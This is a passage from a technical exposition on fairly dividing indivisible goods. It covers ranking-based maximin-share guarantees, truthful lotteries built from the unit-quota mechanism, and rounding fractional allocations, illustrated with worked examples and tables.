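The sequence starts 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 1, and the organiser can assign the last five turns freely. Everyone gets at least 3/11 of her MMS.

Amanatidis and colleagues had already used deadlines in 2016, but they could only show that the schedule works for guarantees slightly below 1/√n. With 10,000 agents, that is less than 1 per cent, while Halpern and Shah's guarantee is about 5 per cent. Like round-robin, these sequences give agents several turns, so an agent may gain by misreporting her ranking.

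### Shorter rankings

Ranking many goods is tedious, so Halpern and Shah also asked what can be guaranteed if agents rank only their k favourites. With n agents and m > n goods, no positive guarantee is possible if k < n−1. If k = n−1, the best possible guarantee is 1/⌊(m−n+2)/2⌋, which matches the unit-quota mechanism's. The last agent in that mechanism takes whatever the others leave, so they don't need to rank anything.

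For k of at least n, they stop the sequence of deadlines after k turns and allocate the rest arbitrarily. This guarantees

(k−n+1)/(m−n+1) · 1/(2H_n)

of the MMS. With five agents and 1,000 goods, ranking four goods guarantees 0.2 per cent, ranking 100 guarantees about 2.1 per cent and ranking all of them guarantees about 22 per cent. No algorithm can guarantee more than about 7.3 per cent from rankings of 100 goods. EF1 requires even more complete rankings, since each agent in this example has to rank at least 995 goods.

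### How close algorithms come to the limit

Babaioff and colleagues stated in 2026 that honest rankings are enough to guarantee 1/(H_n+1) of the MMS, but they left out the details of the proof. The table compares this figure with the limit and with the two guarantees from picking sequences.

| Agents | Limit, 1/H_n | 1/(H_n+1) | Deadlines, 1/(2H_n) | Repeated 1, 2, …, n, n: 2/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
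| 2 | 66.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 35.3% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 34.1% | 25.5% | 17.1% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 19.3% | 16.2% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

For up to five agents, the simple repeated sequence has the best guarantee of the three. Its guarantee remains better than the deadline method's for up to 11 agents, but falls much faster beyond that. The guarantee of 1/(H_n+1) gets closer to the limit in relative terms as the number of agents grows, while the deadline method's guarantee is always half the limit.

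### Missing information

The agents in the impossibility proof would be easy to satisfy if the organiser knew their values. Agent 2 has one large good, agent 3 has two, and so on. The organiser could give good 1 to agent 2, good 2 to agent 3 and so on up to agent n, and each would get at least her full MMS. Agent 1, who values all goods equally, could take the remaining m−n+1 goods, and she needs only ⌊m/n⌋. But all the agents submit the same ranking, so the organiser cannot tell who needs only one good and who needs many.

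This limit holds even if computing power is unlimited and every agent reports honestly. Algorithms that know the agents' values can guarantee 7/9 of the MMS for any number of agents, whereas the most that rankings alone can guarantee falls towards zero as n grows.

Requiring truthfulness causes a separate loss. Babaioff and Frosh prove that, with three or more agents, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee more than 9/10 of the MMS, even if it uses full values. For mechanisms that use only rankings, requiring truthfulness in expectation need not lower the guarantee much further, because a lottery can guarantee 1/(H_{n−1}+2) ex post. The truthful mechanism of Ma and colleagues achieves a constant guarantee, but it uses values.

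## A truthful lottery built from unfair truthful mechanisms

The unit-quota mechanism is truthful, but it gives every agent except the last a single good. In 2026, Babaioff and colleagues used it to build a truthful lottery that is much fairer. They average several runs of the mechanism, then change which goods each agent receives together without changing her probability of receiving each good.

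### Tables of probabilities

A fractional allocation is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each good. The entry f_{i,x} is the probability that agent i receives good x. Each column adds up to 1 because exactly one agent receives each good.

Every lottery over allocations has such a table, but different lotteries can share the same one. With two agents, for example, each receives each good with probability 1/2 whether the organiser tosses one coin to decide who gets everything or a separate coin for each good.

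As with any lottery when values are additive, an agent's expected value depends only on these probabilities, which make up her row of the table:

E[v_i(A_i)] = Σ_x f_{i,x} · v_i(x).

An agent who maximizes expected value is therefore indifferent between lotteries that give her the same row of the table. So a randomized mechanism is truthful in expectation exactly when no agent can raise the expected value of her row by lying.

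This argument needs additive values. If a and b are a left and a right shoe, the organiser can toss a coin for the pair or give each agent one shoe at random. Both methods give the same table, but a single shoe is worth nothing to an agent who values only the pair. The agents must also be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected value. An agent who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 10 or nothing will care how the organiser combines the goods.

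### Two kinds of truthful lottery

A mechanism is truthful in expectation (TIE) if honest reporting maximizes an agent's expected value, whatever the others report. The expectation is only over the mechanism's random draw, so an agent needs no beliefs about what the others will report. Ma and colleagues trace the idea to Archer and Tardos, and credit Mossel and Tamuz with applying it to fair division.

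Universal truthfulness is a stricter condition. A universally truthful mechanism randomly selects one of several deterministic truthful mechanisms, independently of the reports, and runs it. Honesty is then best even for an agent who knows the result of the draw in advance, so her attitude to risk makes no difference. One example is a serial quota mechanism with a randomly drawn order of agents.

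A universally truthful lottery can guarantee no more fairness ex post than the deterministic mechanisms it randomizes over, because any guarantee that holds in every outcome must hold for each of those mechanisms. For example, if two agents must divide all m goods, no universally truthful lottery can guarantee more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of the maximin share (MMS) ex post.

With five or more goods, no deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates everything to two agents is always EF1. But *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) gives a TIE mechanism for two agents that is always EF1. It splits the goods into two bundles so that the allocation is EF1 whichever agent gets which bundle, then tosses a fair coin to assign them. Each agent gets each good with probability 1/2 whatever anyone reports, so lying cannot change her expected value.

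Rankings are enough to find such a split. Each agent's first good is paired with her second, her third with her fourth and so on, with a worthless good added if the number is odd. A link joins the two goods in each pair. Every good then has one link from each agent, so the links form closed loops in which the two agents' links alternate. Each loop therefore has an even number of goods, and placing them alternately in the two bundles separates every pair. Each agent thus receives one good from each of her pairs. Once the other agent's good from her top pair is removed, each of that agent's remaining goods is worth no more to her than her own good from the pair before.

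Suppose both agents rank four goods in the order a, b, c, d, and agent 1 values them at 6, 5, 4 and 1. Two splits separate all the pairs: {a, c} with {b, d}, and {a, d} with {b, c}. Suppose the organiser uses the first split in this case, and agent 1 gets the bundle with a if the coin lands heads. If she ranks c above b instead, only the second split separates all the pairs.

| Agent 1's report | Value on heads | Value on tails | Expected value |
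|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (honest) | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| a, c, b, d | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The lie doesn't raise her expected value. But if she knew that the coin would land tails, she would lie to get 9 instead of 6, so the mechanism is not universally truthful. She would also lie if she disliked risk, because getting 7 or 9 is safer than getting 10 or 6. A TIE mechanism therefore no longer protects against lies when agents are risk-averse. In this example, agent 2 keeps the EF1 guarantee despite the lie, because the new split still separates the pairs in agent 2's ranking.

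### Keeping the odds and replacing the outcomes

Babaioff and colleagues combine the two kinds of lottery. They start with a universally truthful mechanism U and work out its table of probabilities for every set of reports. They then design another mechanism R that always has the same table as U but produces fairer outcomes.

R is truthful in expectation. An honest report is at least as good for an agent as any lie in every deterministic mechanism that U can draw, so it maximizes her expected value under U. Her expected value depends only on the table, and R has the same table as U, so an honest report also maximizes her expected value under R.

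The outcomes of R need not come from any truthful mechanism. The organiser can use the reports to decide which goods an agent receives together, as long as the agent's probability of receiving each good stays the same. This is how R avoids the limits on deterministic truthful mechanisms.

Bu and Tao's mechanism for two agents fits this pattern. Giving all the items to the winner of a coin toss is universally truthful because it ignores the reports, but the loser gets nothing. The mechanism instead splits the items into two bundles, chosen so that either way of assigning them is EF1, and tosses a coin to decide who gets which. Each agent still gets each item with probability 1/2, so the table of probabilities is the same.

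The choice of table limits which outcomes the replacement can use. A single run of the unit-quota mechanism gives a table in which every probability is 0 or 1, so only one outcome fits it. The designer needs a truthful table that leaves enough freedom to avoid unfair outcomes.

### The uniform table

The simplest truthful table is the uniform one, in which every entry is 1/n whatever anyone reports. It gives everyone her proportional share ex ante but cannot guarantee more than 1/n of the MMS ex post.

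To prove this limit, Babaioff and colleagues use n−1 large goods and n small ones. Agent 1 values each large good at 1 and each small good at 1/n. The other agents value each small good at 1 and each large good at 0. Any further goods are worthless to everyone. Each agent's MMS is 1, because agent 1 can put each large good in its own bundle and all the small goods in the last bundle, and the others can put one small good in each bundle.

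1. Agent 1 gets each large good with probability 1/n. There are n−1 of them, so the probability that she gets at least one is at most (n−1)/n. In some possible outcome, she gets none.
2. In that outcome, each of the other n−1 agents needs a small good, because otherwise she has nothing of value.
3. This leaves at most one small good for agent 1, and it gives her 1/n of her MMS.

With ten agents, one of them may therefore get a tenth of her MMS or less, even if the organiser knows all the values. The proof uses only one agent's probabilities, so the limit applies to every mechanism in which some agent never has more than a 1/n chance of getting any particular good.

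Bu and Tao show that the uniform table can reach 1/n. They divide each agent's ranking into groups of n goods, adding worthless goods if necessary. Every good belongs to n groups, one for each agent. By Hall's marriage theorem, there are n allocations in which every agent gets exactly one good from each of her groups and, across all n allocations, gets each good exactly once. Drawing one of these allocations at random produces the uniform table.

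The good an agent gets from one group is worth at least as much to her as the last good in that group and as each good in the next. Adding up over the groups, her bundle is worth at least 1/n of the total value of the goods from her n-th favourite down. As in the deadline method, these goods together are worth at least her MMS, so she gets at least 1/n of it. Bu and Tao also show that adding a single good to her bundle would always bring her up to her proportional share.

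EF1 is out of reach for the uniform table with three agents. Bu and Tao prove this with four goods:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose every outcome were EF1. If agent 1 received none of a, c and d, someone else would hold two of them, and agent 1 would still envy that agent after the better one was removed. So she always receives at least one. Since she receives each with probability 1/3, the expected number is 1, so she must always receive exactly one. Likewise, agent 2 always receives exactly one of b, c and d, and agent 3 exactly one of a, b and c.

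Now suppose agent 3 gets c. Agent 3 cannot also get d, because agent 1 would have at most a and b, worth 3 to her, and she values c and d at 4 each. So agent 1 or agent 2 gets d, and by symmetry we can assume it is agent 1. She then cannot have a, and neither can agent 3, so a goes to agent 2. Agent 2 also needs one of b, c and d, and only b is left. But agent 3 values their own bundle at 2 and each of agent 2's goods at 4, so they would still envy agent 2 after one of those goods was removed.

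Weaker forms of envy-freeness are still possible. For any number of agents n, Bu and Tao find outcomes for the uniform table in which envy can be eliminated by removing at most n−1 goods from the envied bundle and adding at most (n−1)² goods to the envious agent's bundle. With five agents, these limits are 4 goods removed and 16 added, however many goods there are. Even with two agents, no deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates every good can guarantee any fixed limits of this kind.

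Bu and Tao get closer to EF1 for three agents by making the table depend on the reports. The organiser divides agent 3's ranking into groups of three goods, and agent 3 gets each good with probability 1/3. If agents 1 and 2 have different favourites in a group, each gets her own favourite with probability 2/3 and has no chance of the other's, while the remaining good is equally likely to go to any of the three agents. If they have the same favourite, each good in the group is equally likely to go to any agent. With a special rule for ties, this mechanism is truthful, and Bu and Tao find outcomes in which removing one good from the envied bundle and adding one to the envious agent's own always ends the envy. But because agent 3 has only a 1/3 chance of each good, the mechanism cannot guarantee more than a third of the MMS.

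### Equal quotas

The idea of replacing the outcomes behind a truthful table came from cake-cutting. In *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*, Aziz and Ye (2013) started with a serial dictatorship in which each agent in turn takes her favourite 1/n of the cake by length. They randomized the order of the agents and used the resulting table to divide the cake.

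With cake, ex ante fairness carries over to every outcome. Each agent's valuation is constant along stretches of the cake, so the organiser can cut each stretch in the proportions the table prescribes, and each agent's piece is worth exactly as much as she expected. Indivisible goods, such as a piano, cannot be cut this way, so an agent can lose some value when the table is turned into an actual allocation.

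The equivalent for indivisible goods is a serial quota mechanism in which each agent picks m/n goods. Babaioff and colleagues point out that its table is no better than the uniform one when there are many goods. Once m is at least 2n², no way of carrying out the table guarantees more than 1/n of the MMS.

For example, with five agents and 50 goods, each quota is 10. Four goods are large, five are small and 41 are worthless, with the same values as before. The agents who want only the small goods are indifferent among the rest, so they can truthfully rank the large goods directly after the small ones. Whoever picks first then takes all nine large and small goods. If each agent is equally likely to go first, agent 1 gets each of these goods with probability 1/5. The proof for the uniform table applies again, so she may get only a fifth of her MMS.

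### Fair tables that invite lies

Some tables are very fair to honest agents but give them a reason to lie. The best known comes from the probabilistic serial rule of Bogomolnaia and Moulin, which treats each good as a cake. All agents eat at the same speed, each starting with her favourite good. When it runs out, she moves on to her favourite among those that remain. Her probability of receiving a good is the share of it she has eaten.

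No honest agent envies another ex ante, since she always eats the best good available. Bu and Tao note that one can also implement this table so that every outcome is EF1. But agents can gain by eating goods in an order other than their true order of preference.

Suppose agent 1 ranks four goods a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, d. If both are honest, agent 1 eats all of a and agent 2 eats all of b, then they share c and d equally. If agent 1 starts with b instead, she gets half of it before turning to a, which agent 2 does not want yet.

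| Agent 1 starts with | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (honest) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The lie gives her a half chance of b instead of a half chance of c, which is at least as good for her under every valuation that fits her ranking. If she values the goods at 5, 4, 3 and 0, her expected value rises from 6.5 to 7.

When there are no more goods than agents, no lie can improve an agent's row under every consistent valuation, but a lie can still help her under particular values. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) give an example with three agents and three goods in *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*. Agent 1 values the goods at 7, 6 and 0, and the other two agents like the second good best. If agent 1 reports her ranking truthfully, she has a 3/4 chance of getting her favourite, for an expected value of 5.25. If she ranks the second good first,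 she has a 1/2 chance of getting her favourite and a 1/3 chance of getting the second good, for an expected value of 5.5.

In their experiments, the proportion of cases in which some agent could gain by lying rose with the number of goods per agent, to about 99 per cent. Finding a profitable lie is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method for two agents.

Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the agents' values, causes a similar problem. In an example by Bu and Tao, agent 1 values six goods at 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and agent 2 values each at 1. The product is largest when agent 1 gets the first two goods and agent 2 gets the rest, which gives both agents a value of 4. If agent 1 claims that the third good is also worth 2, she gets it too, and her true value rises to 5.

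### The cyclic unit-quota rule

Babaioff and colleagues take their table from the unit-quota mechanism. They fix an order of the agents and consider its n cyclic shifts, which for three agents are 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2. They run the unit-quota mechanism on each shift with the same rankings. The cyclic unit-quota rule (CUQ) is the average of the n results:

CUQ_{i,x} = (number of shifts in which agent i receives x) / n.

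CUQ is truthful. Suppose we draw one of the n shifts at random and run the unit-quota mechanism on it. This lottery is universally truthful, because reporting the same consistent ranking is best for an agent in every position. By the replacement argument, every other lottery with this table is truthful in expectation.

CUQ also gives every agent at least her proportional share ex ante, by much the same argument as for picking sequences with random positions. Across the n shifts, she takes each position exactly once. In each position j before the last, she gets a good worth at least as much to her as her j-th favourite. In the last position, she gets at least the value of everything below her top n−1. Her values across the n shifts therefore add up to at least v(M) and average at least v(M)/n. Using all n! orders would give the same guarantee, but for ten agents it would take more than 3.6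 million runs instead of CUQ's 10.

Take three agents and six goods, with the order 1, 2, 3 and these rankings:

- Agent 1: a, b, c, d, e, f
- Agent 2: a, d, b, c, e, f
- Agent 3: b, a, c, d, e, f

The three runs give:

| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | d | b, c, e, f |
| 2, 3, 1 | c, d, e, f | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c, d, e, f | b |

Agent 1 receives a in two of the three runs, so her probability of getting it is 2/3. Agent 3 receives b every time. The full table is:

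| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each row adds up to 2, so each agent gets two goods in expectation. For every k, agent 1 gets at least k/3 of her top k goods in expectation. By the dominance test, her row is at least as good as a 1/3 chance of each good, for any values consistent with her ranking.

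But agent 1 may still envy another agent ex ante. Suppose she values a and b at 3 each and the rest at 0. Her expected value is 2/3 of 3, or 2, which is her proportional share. Agent 3 gets b for certain, so agent 1 values agent 3's lottery at 3. If she reported b first, her expected value would still be 2. The top-set rule of Ma and colleagues, which also uses only rankings to set the probabilities, avoids such envy.

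In the example with n−1 large and n small goods, CUQ gives agent 1 a much better chance of receiving her full MMS than the uniform table does. The other agents always pick small goods, so she gets her favourite large good in every shift, and that good alone is worth her full MMS.

If all agents submit the same ranking, CUQ coincides with the uniform table. The proof of the 1/n limit relies on agents who want different things, so this is a smaller problem than it seems. If all agents instead share agent 1's values, the organiser can put all the small goods in one bundle and each large good in its own, then assign the bundles at random. Each agent then gets each good with probability 1/n and always receives her full MMS.

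The three runs in the example with six goods are themselves unfair, since two of the agents always get a single good and the third gets four. If all the goods are equally valuable, everyone's MMS is the value of two goods, and two agents get only half of theirs. The following lottery, in which each outcome has probability 1/3, has exactly the same table:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
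|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, e | c, d | b, f |
| 2 | a, f | d, e | b, c |
| 3 | c, d | a, f | b, e |

Every agent now receives two goods in every outcome, with the same chance of each good as before. The mechanism stays truthful only if the organiser can match CUQ's table for every possible set of rankings. Babaioff and colleagues do this by dividing the last agent's large bundle among all the agents, which guarantees each agent 1/(H_{n−1}+2) of her MMS.

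## Carrying out the lottery so that every outcome is fair

To make the outcomes behind CUQ fair, Babaioff and colleagues let the agents keep the goods they pick in each run but divide the leftovers among everyone. The CUQ table must stay exactly the same for the lottery to remain truthful in expectation.

They prove that this is always possible, and that every outcome gives each agent at least

1/(H_{n−1} + 2)

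of her truncated proportional share (TPS), and thus of her maximin share (MMS). With five agents and 1,000 goods, a single run of the unit-quota mechanism guarantees only 1/498 of the MMS. The lottery built from five such runs guarantees about 24 per cent, and this figure does not fall if there are more goods.

### Dividing the leftovers

In each cyclic shift, every agent picks one good, including the agent who goes last. These n goods stay with the agents who picked them. The other m−n goods are the leftovers, and the agent in position k receives the portion

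1/((n−k+1) · H_n)

of each of them. At this stage the portions are fractions of goods, as if the goods could be cut.

The size of the portion comes from the fact that after we remove any r goods, the rest are worth at least n−r times an agent's TPS to her. If we cap the value of each good at her TPS, the capped values add up to exactly n times her TPS, by the definition of the TPS. Removing r goods lowers this total by at most r times her TPS, and the true values of the remaining goods are at least as high as the capped ones.

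When the agent in position k picks, k−1 goods are gone, so the rest are worth at least n−k+1 times her TPS. They consist of the leftovers and the n−k+1 goods that she and the later agents pick, and she likes none of those goods better than her own. Her pick and 1/(n−k+1) of the leftovers would therefore be worth at least her full TPS. But if every agent received such a portion, the portions would add up to

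1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1 = H_n,

which is more than there is to share. Dividing each portion by H_n makes them add up to 1. This is the same sum as in the proof of the limit for rankings.

In the example with three agents and six goods, H_3 is 11/6, so the portions for the first, second and third positions are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. The agents' rankings are a, b, c, d, e, f for agent 1, then a, d, b, c, e, f for agent 2, and b, a, c, d, e, f for agent 3. The picks and portions are:

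| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, then 2/11 | d, then 3/11 | b, then 6/11 | c, e, f |
| 2, 3, 1 | c, then 6/11 | a, then 2/11 | b, then 3/11 | d, e, f |
| 3, 1, 2 | a, then 3/11 | d, then 6/11 | b, then 2/11 | c, e, f |

The portions add up to 1 in every shift. Each agent's portions also add up to 1 over the three shifts, because she takes each position once. The rest of the construction works for any portions, as long as none of these sums exceeds 1.

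### Goods an agent may not receive

The average of the three shifts must now match CUQ. Counting is easiest in whole units over all n shifts. To match CUQ, an agent must receive one unit of a good for every shift in which she picks it, and one more if the good is a leftover in the shift where she goes last, since she would have taken it there.

Goods e and f are leftovers in every shift, so under CUQ each agent should receive one unit of each. Agent 1 receives 2/11 + 6/11 + 3/11 = 1 of each. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same three portions in a different order, so they also get one unit of each.

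Good c is a problem because it is a leftover in only two of the shifts. Agent 1 picks it in the second shift, where she goes last, which gives her the one unit she should get under CUQ. Her portions of c in the other two shifts would raise her total to 16/11, so her probability of getting c would be 16/33 instead of 1/3.

Babaioff and colleagues therefore give an agent no part of a leftover good if anyone picks that good in the shift where she goes last. In the example, agent 1 gets no part of c in the first and third shifts. Agents 2 and 3 get no part of d in the second shift, because agent 2 picks d both in the shift where he goes last and in the shift where agent 3 goes last.

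### Filling the gaps

Some goods are now only partly allocated. The first shift has 2/11 of c left over, the second has 5/11 of d and the third has 3/11 of c. Some agents have less than CUQ assigns them, and the organiser can use these leftover fractions to make up the difference.

This works one good at a time. For each good, the organiser draws up a table with a row for every agent and a column for every shift. Each row has to add up to what CUQ owes the agent, and each column has to add up to 1, since every shift must allocate the whole good. For c, the table starts like this:

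| | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 3, 1 | Order 3, 1, 2 | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 3/11 | 0 | 6/11 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 6/11 | 0 | 2/11 | 1 |
| To spare | 2/11 | 0 | 3/11 | |

Agent 2 has 9/11 of c and needs another 2/11, while agent 3 has 8/11 and needs another 3/11. The organiser can give agent 2 the spare 2/11 in the first shift and agent 3 the spare 3/11 in the third. Only agent 1 is short of d, so her share in the second shift rises from 6/11 to 1.

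In general, the organiser fills the table greedily, repeatedly choosing any row and any column that are below their targets and raising the entry where they meet until one of them reaches its target. This takes at most 2n steps. The row targets add up to n, and so do the column targets, so the last row and the last column reach their targets together.

The method requires that no row or column starts above its target. No column does, because the portions in a shift add up to at most 1. No row does either. If a good is left over in the shift where an agent goes last, CUQ requires that she get one unit of it in addition to her picks, and her portions over all shifts add up to at most that amount. If someone picks the good in that shift, the agent has only her own picks of it, which is exactly the amount CUQ requires.

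The method also never raises an entry that must stay at zero. If another agent picks the good in a shift, the column for that shift is already full. If someone picks it in the shift where the agent goes last, her row is already full.

After this step, the agents in the example hold:

| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a; 2/11 each of e and f | d; 5/11 of c; 3/11 each of e and f | b; 6/11 each of c, e and f |
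| 2, 3, 1 | c and d; 6/11 each of e and f | a; 2/11 each of e and f | b; 3/11 each of e and f |
| 3, 1, 2 | a; 3/11 each of e and f | d; 6/11 each of c, e and f | b; 5/11 of c; 2/11 each of e and f |

The average of the three rows is exactly the CUQ table. For example, agent 3 has 6/11 + 5/11 = 1 unit of c over the three shifts, so she receives c with probability 1/3.

### From fractions to whole goods

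The organiser turns each shift into a lottery over allocations of whole goods, using the fractions as probabilities. Drawing independently for each good could leave an agent with far less than she expects. A better method coordinates the draws so that she never falls short by more than the value of one good.

Take agent 3 in the first shift, who has b and 6/11 each of c, e and f. The organiser goes down her ranking and cuts her fractions into blocks that each add up to one unit:

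- Her first block is all of b.
- Her second block is 6/11 of c and 5/11 of e.
- Her third block is the remaining 1/11 of e and 6/11 of f, so it is incomplete.

Agent 2 has one block with *d* and another with 5/11 of *c* and 3/11 each of *e* and *f*. Agent 1 has one block with *a* and an incomplete block with 2/11 each of *e* and *f*. In every outcome, an agent must receive exactly one good from each of its complete blocks and at most one from an incomplete block.

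This is possible by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which states that any square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1 is a weighted average of one-to-one assignments of rows to columns. Here the rows are blocks and the columns are goods. The two incomplete blocks lack 7/11 and 4/11, so adding one worthless good fills both and makes the table square.

To find the assignments, the organiser chooses one that uses only positive entries, gives it as much weight as those entries allow, subtracts it and repeats. Every step reduces at least one entry to zero, so the process ends. For the first shift, one possible result is:

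| Probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/11 | a | c, d | b, e, f |
| 2/11 | a, f | c, d | b, e |
| 3/11 | a | d, e | b, c, f |
| 2/11 | a, e | d, f | b, c |
| 1/11 | a | d, f | b, c, e |

Agent 3 receives c in the last three outcomes, which have a total probability of 6/11, as required.

In any outcome, an agent receives her expected number of top k goods, rounded up or down, because each block entirely within her top k contributes one good and at most one other block can contribute. For example, agent 3's top four goods are b, a, c and d, and she expects 17/11 of them in the first shift, so she always gets one or two. Ma and colleagues use this property to describe the standard rounding method.

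The counting test for rankings then limits how much she can lose. Let d_k again be the drop in value from her k-th good to the next, P_k the number of top-k goods she expects and c_k the number she gets. Her expected value minus her actual value is

Σ_k d_k · (P_k − c_k).

A good is split if she receives it with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For every k above her best split good, P_k is a whole number and equals c_k. From that good down, P_k − c_k is less than 1. The difference is therefore at most the sum of the drops in value from her best split good to the end of her ranking, which equals the value of that good.

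Rankings are enough for this step as well, because the organiser forms the blocks using only the order of the goods, and the proof holds for every additive valuation consistent with that order. An agent with ties can rank the tied goods in any order and still have the same protection.

In their 2021 work on the TPS, Babaioff and colleagues call the result a faithful implementation of the fractional allocation. They trace the method to a 1990 scheduling paper by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos, who produced a single rounded schedule rather than a lottery. Srinivasan's randomized version followed in 2008, and Haris Aziz described the version with blocks in 2020. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020), by Freeman, Shah and Vaish, uses a more general theorem by Eric Budish and others, which also allows upper and lower limits on certain groups of entries in the table and includes the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem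 as a special case.

### Why the organiser rounds each shift separately

Applying this rounding method directly to the CUQ table would be simpler, but Ma and colleagues point out that the good an agent loses could then be worth as much as her whole TPS.

Suppose ten agents have identical values for nine large goods worth 10 each and ten small goods worth 1 each. Each agent's TPS and MMS are both 10. If they all submit the same ranking, CUQ gives everyone a 1/10 chance of each good. An agent's first block then contains the nine large goods and one small one, and her second block contains the other nine small goods. In some outcome she gets the small good from her first block and at most one more from her second, so her bundle is worth at most 2, a fifth of her TPS.

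Rounding each shift separately avoids this. The first nine agents in a shift each keep a large good. The last agent picks a small good and receives 1/H_10, or about 34 per cent, of each of the nine leftovers. Her total is about 4.07 small goods, so she always gets at least four, worth 40 per cent of her TPS.

The improvement comes from the pick, which each agent keeps in every outcome of the shift. All the split goods were still available when she chose it, so she values none of them more than her pick. The pick therefore makes up for whatever she loses through rounding.

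### Proof of the guarantee

Suppose an agent is in position k of some shift. Let T be her TPS, y the good she picks, F the set of leftovers she receives a portion of, and s = n−k+1. Her portion of each good in F is at least 1/(s·H_n).

1. Before rounding, her bundle is worth at least v(y) + v(F)/(s·H_n). Rounding costs her at most the value of one split good, which is no more than v(y), and she always keeps y. In every outcome she therefore gets at least the larger of v(y) and v(F)/(s·H_n).

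2. At most 2n−k goods are missing from F. The missing goods are the n that agents pick in this shift and the n that they pick in the shift where she goes last, and these two sets have at least k goods in common. One of the missing goods is y, so the construction sets at most 2n−k−1 goods to zero for her. Babaioff and colleagues state this limit as 2n−r−1, where r is the rank of y in her own order. Their figure is never smaller, because only k−1 goods were gone when she picked and r is therefore at most k.

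3. Let ρ be 1/(H_{n−1}+2). If y is worth at least ρT, she already has what the theorem promises. Otherwise, every good from her k-th favourite down is worth less than ρT, because she ranks none of them above y.

4. All goods except her top k−1 are together worth at least sT. In the worst case, the goods missing from F are her top 2n−k. Those ranked from k to 2n−k number 2s−1, and each is worth less than ρT. This leaves

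v(F) ≥ (s − (2s−1)ρ) · T.

5. She receives a portion of at least 1/(s·H_n) of this, so her bundle is worth at least

((1 − (2 − 1/s)ρ) / H_n) · T.

Since s is at most n, this is smallest when s = n. It then equals ρT, because ρ · (H_n + 2 − 1/n) = 1 and H_n − 1/n = H_{n−1}.

For three agents, ρ is 2/7. If the first agent in a shift makes a pick worth less than 2/7 of her TPS, step 4 shows that F is worth at least 3 − 5 · 2/7 = 11/7 of her TPS. Her 2/11 portion is then worth at least 2/7 of her TPS. The same calculation gives bounds of about 0.31 for the second agent and 0.39 for the third. The first agent has the weakest bound because her portion of the leftovers is the smallest and the construction may set more of them to zero for her.

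Babaioff and colleagues calculate that before rounding, each agent's fractional bundle is worth at least 1/(H_{n−1}+1) of her MMS, and that the loss from rounding lowers this guarantee to 1/(H_{n−1}+2).

### Why an agent's ranking must stay the same

Step 2 relied on the two sets of picks having at least k goods in common. The agent in question picks k-th in the shift. In the shift where she goes last, she and the k−1 agents before her pick in the same order, but the other n−k agents go before them.

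Every good that these k agents pick in the first case is also gone by the end of the second. We can show this by taking the k agents in order. If one of them picks x in the first case, earlier agents in the group had already taken every good that this agent ranks above x. By the same argument for those earlier agents, these goods are also gone when this agent's turn comes in the second case. The agent therefore picks x unless someone else already has it.

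This argument requires each agent to use the same ranking in both shifts. An agent with ties could honestly use different rankings, but this might harm someone else.

Suppose there are ten agents, and agent 1 values eight large goods at 11 each and eleven small goods at 2 each, so her TPS is 11. The other nine agents value all nineteen goods equally, and the organiser lets them break ties differently in each shift. In the shift where agent 1 goes ninth, the eight agents before her take the eight large goods. She and the last agent each pick a small one, which leaves nine small goods.

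In the shift where agent 1 goes last, the other nine agents could pick exactly those nine small goods. She would then receive no part of any leftovers in the shift where she goes ninth, only her pick. That pick is worth 2/11 of her TPS, or about 18 per cent, which is less than the roughly 21 per cent the theorem guarantees with ten agents.

With fixed rankings, at most one of the nine leftovers can be off limits to an agent in ninth place. Agent 1 would receive about 17 per cent of each of the other eight. Adding her pick gives her about 2.4 small goods, so she would get at least two small goods in every outcome, worth 36 per cent of her TPS.

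The organiser can keep each agent's ranking the same across shifts by asking the agent to rank tied goods once, before the first shift. If agents report values instead of rankings, the organiser can break ties alphabetically in every shift.

### A shorter list of outcomes

To run the whole lottery, the organiser draws one of the n shifts with equal probability and then draws one of that shift's outcomes. In the example, five outcomes are enough for each shift. One outcome appears in both the first and third shifts, so there are 14 different outcomes.

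Linear programming can shorten such a list. The unknowns are new probabilities for the outcomes, which must add up to 1 and give each agent the same probability of each good as before. The organiser can leave out one agent's conditions, because each good's probabilities add up to 1 across the agents and hers will be right if everyone else's are. This leaves m(n−1) + 1 conditions. If such a program has a solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than conditions, and efficient methods can find it.

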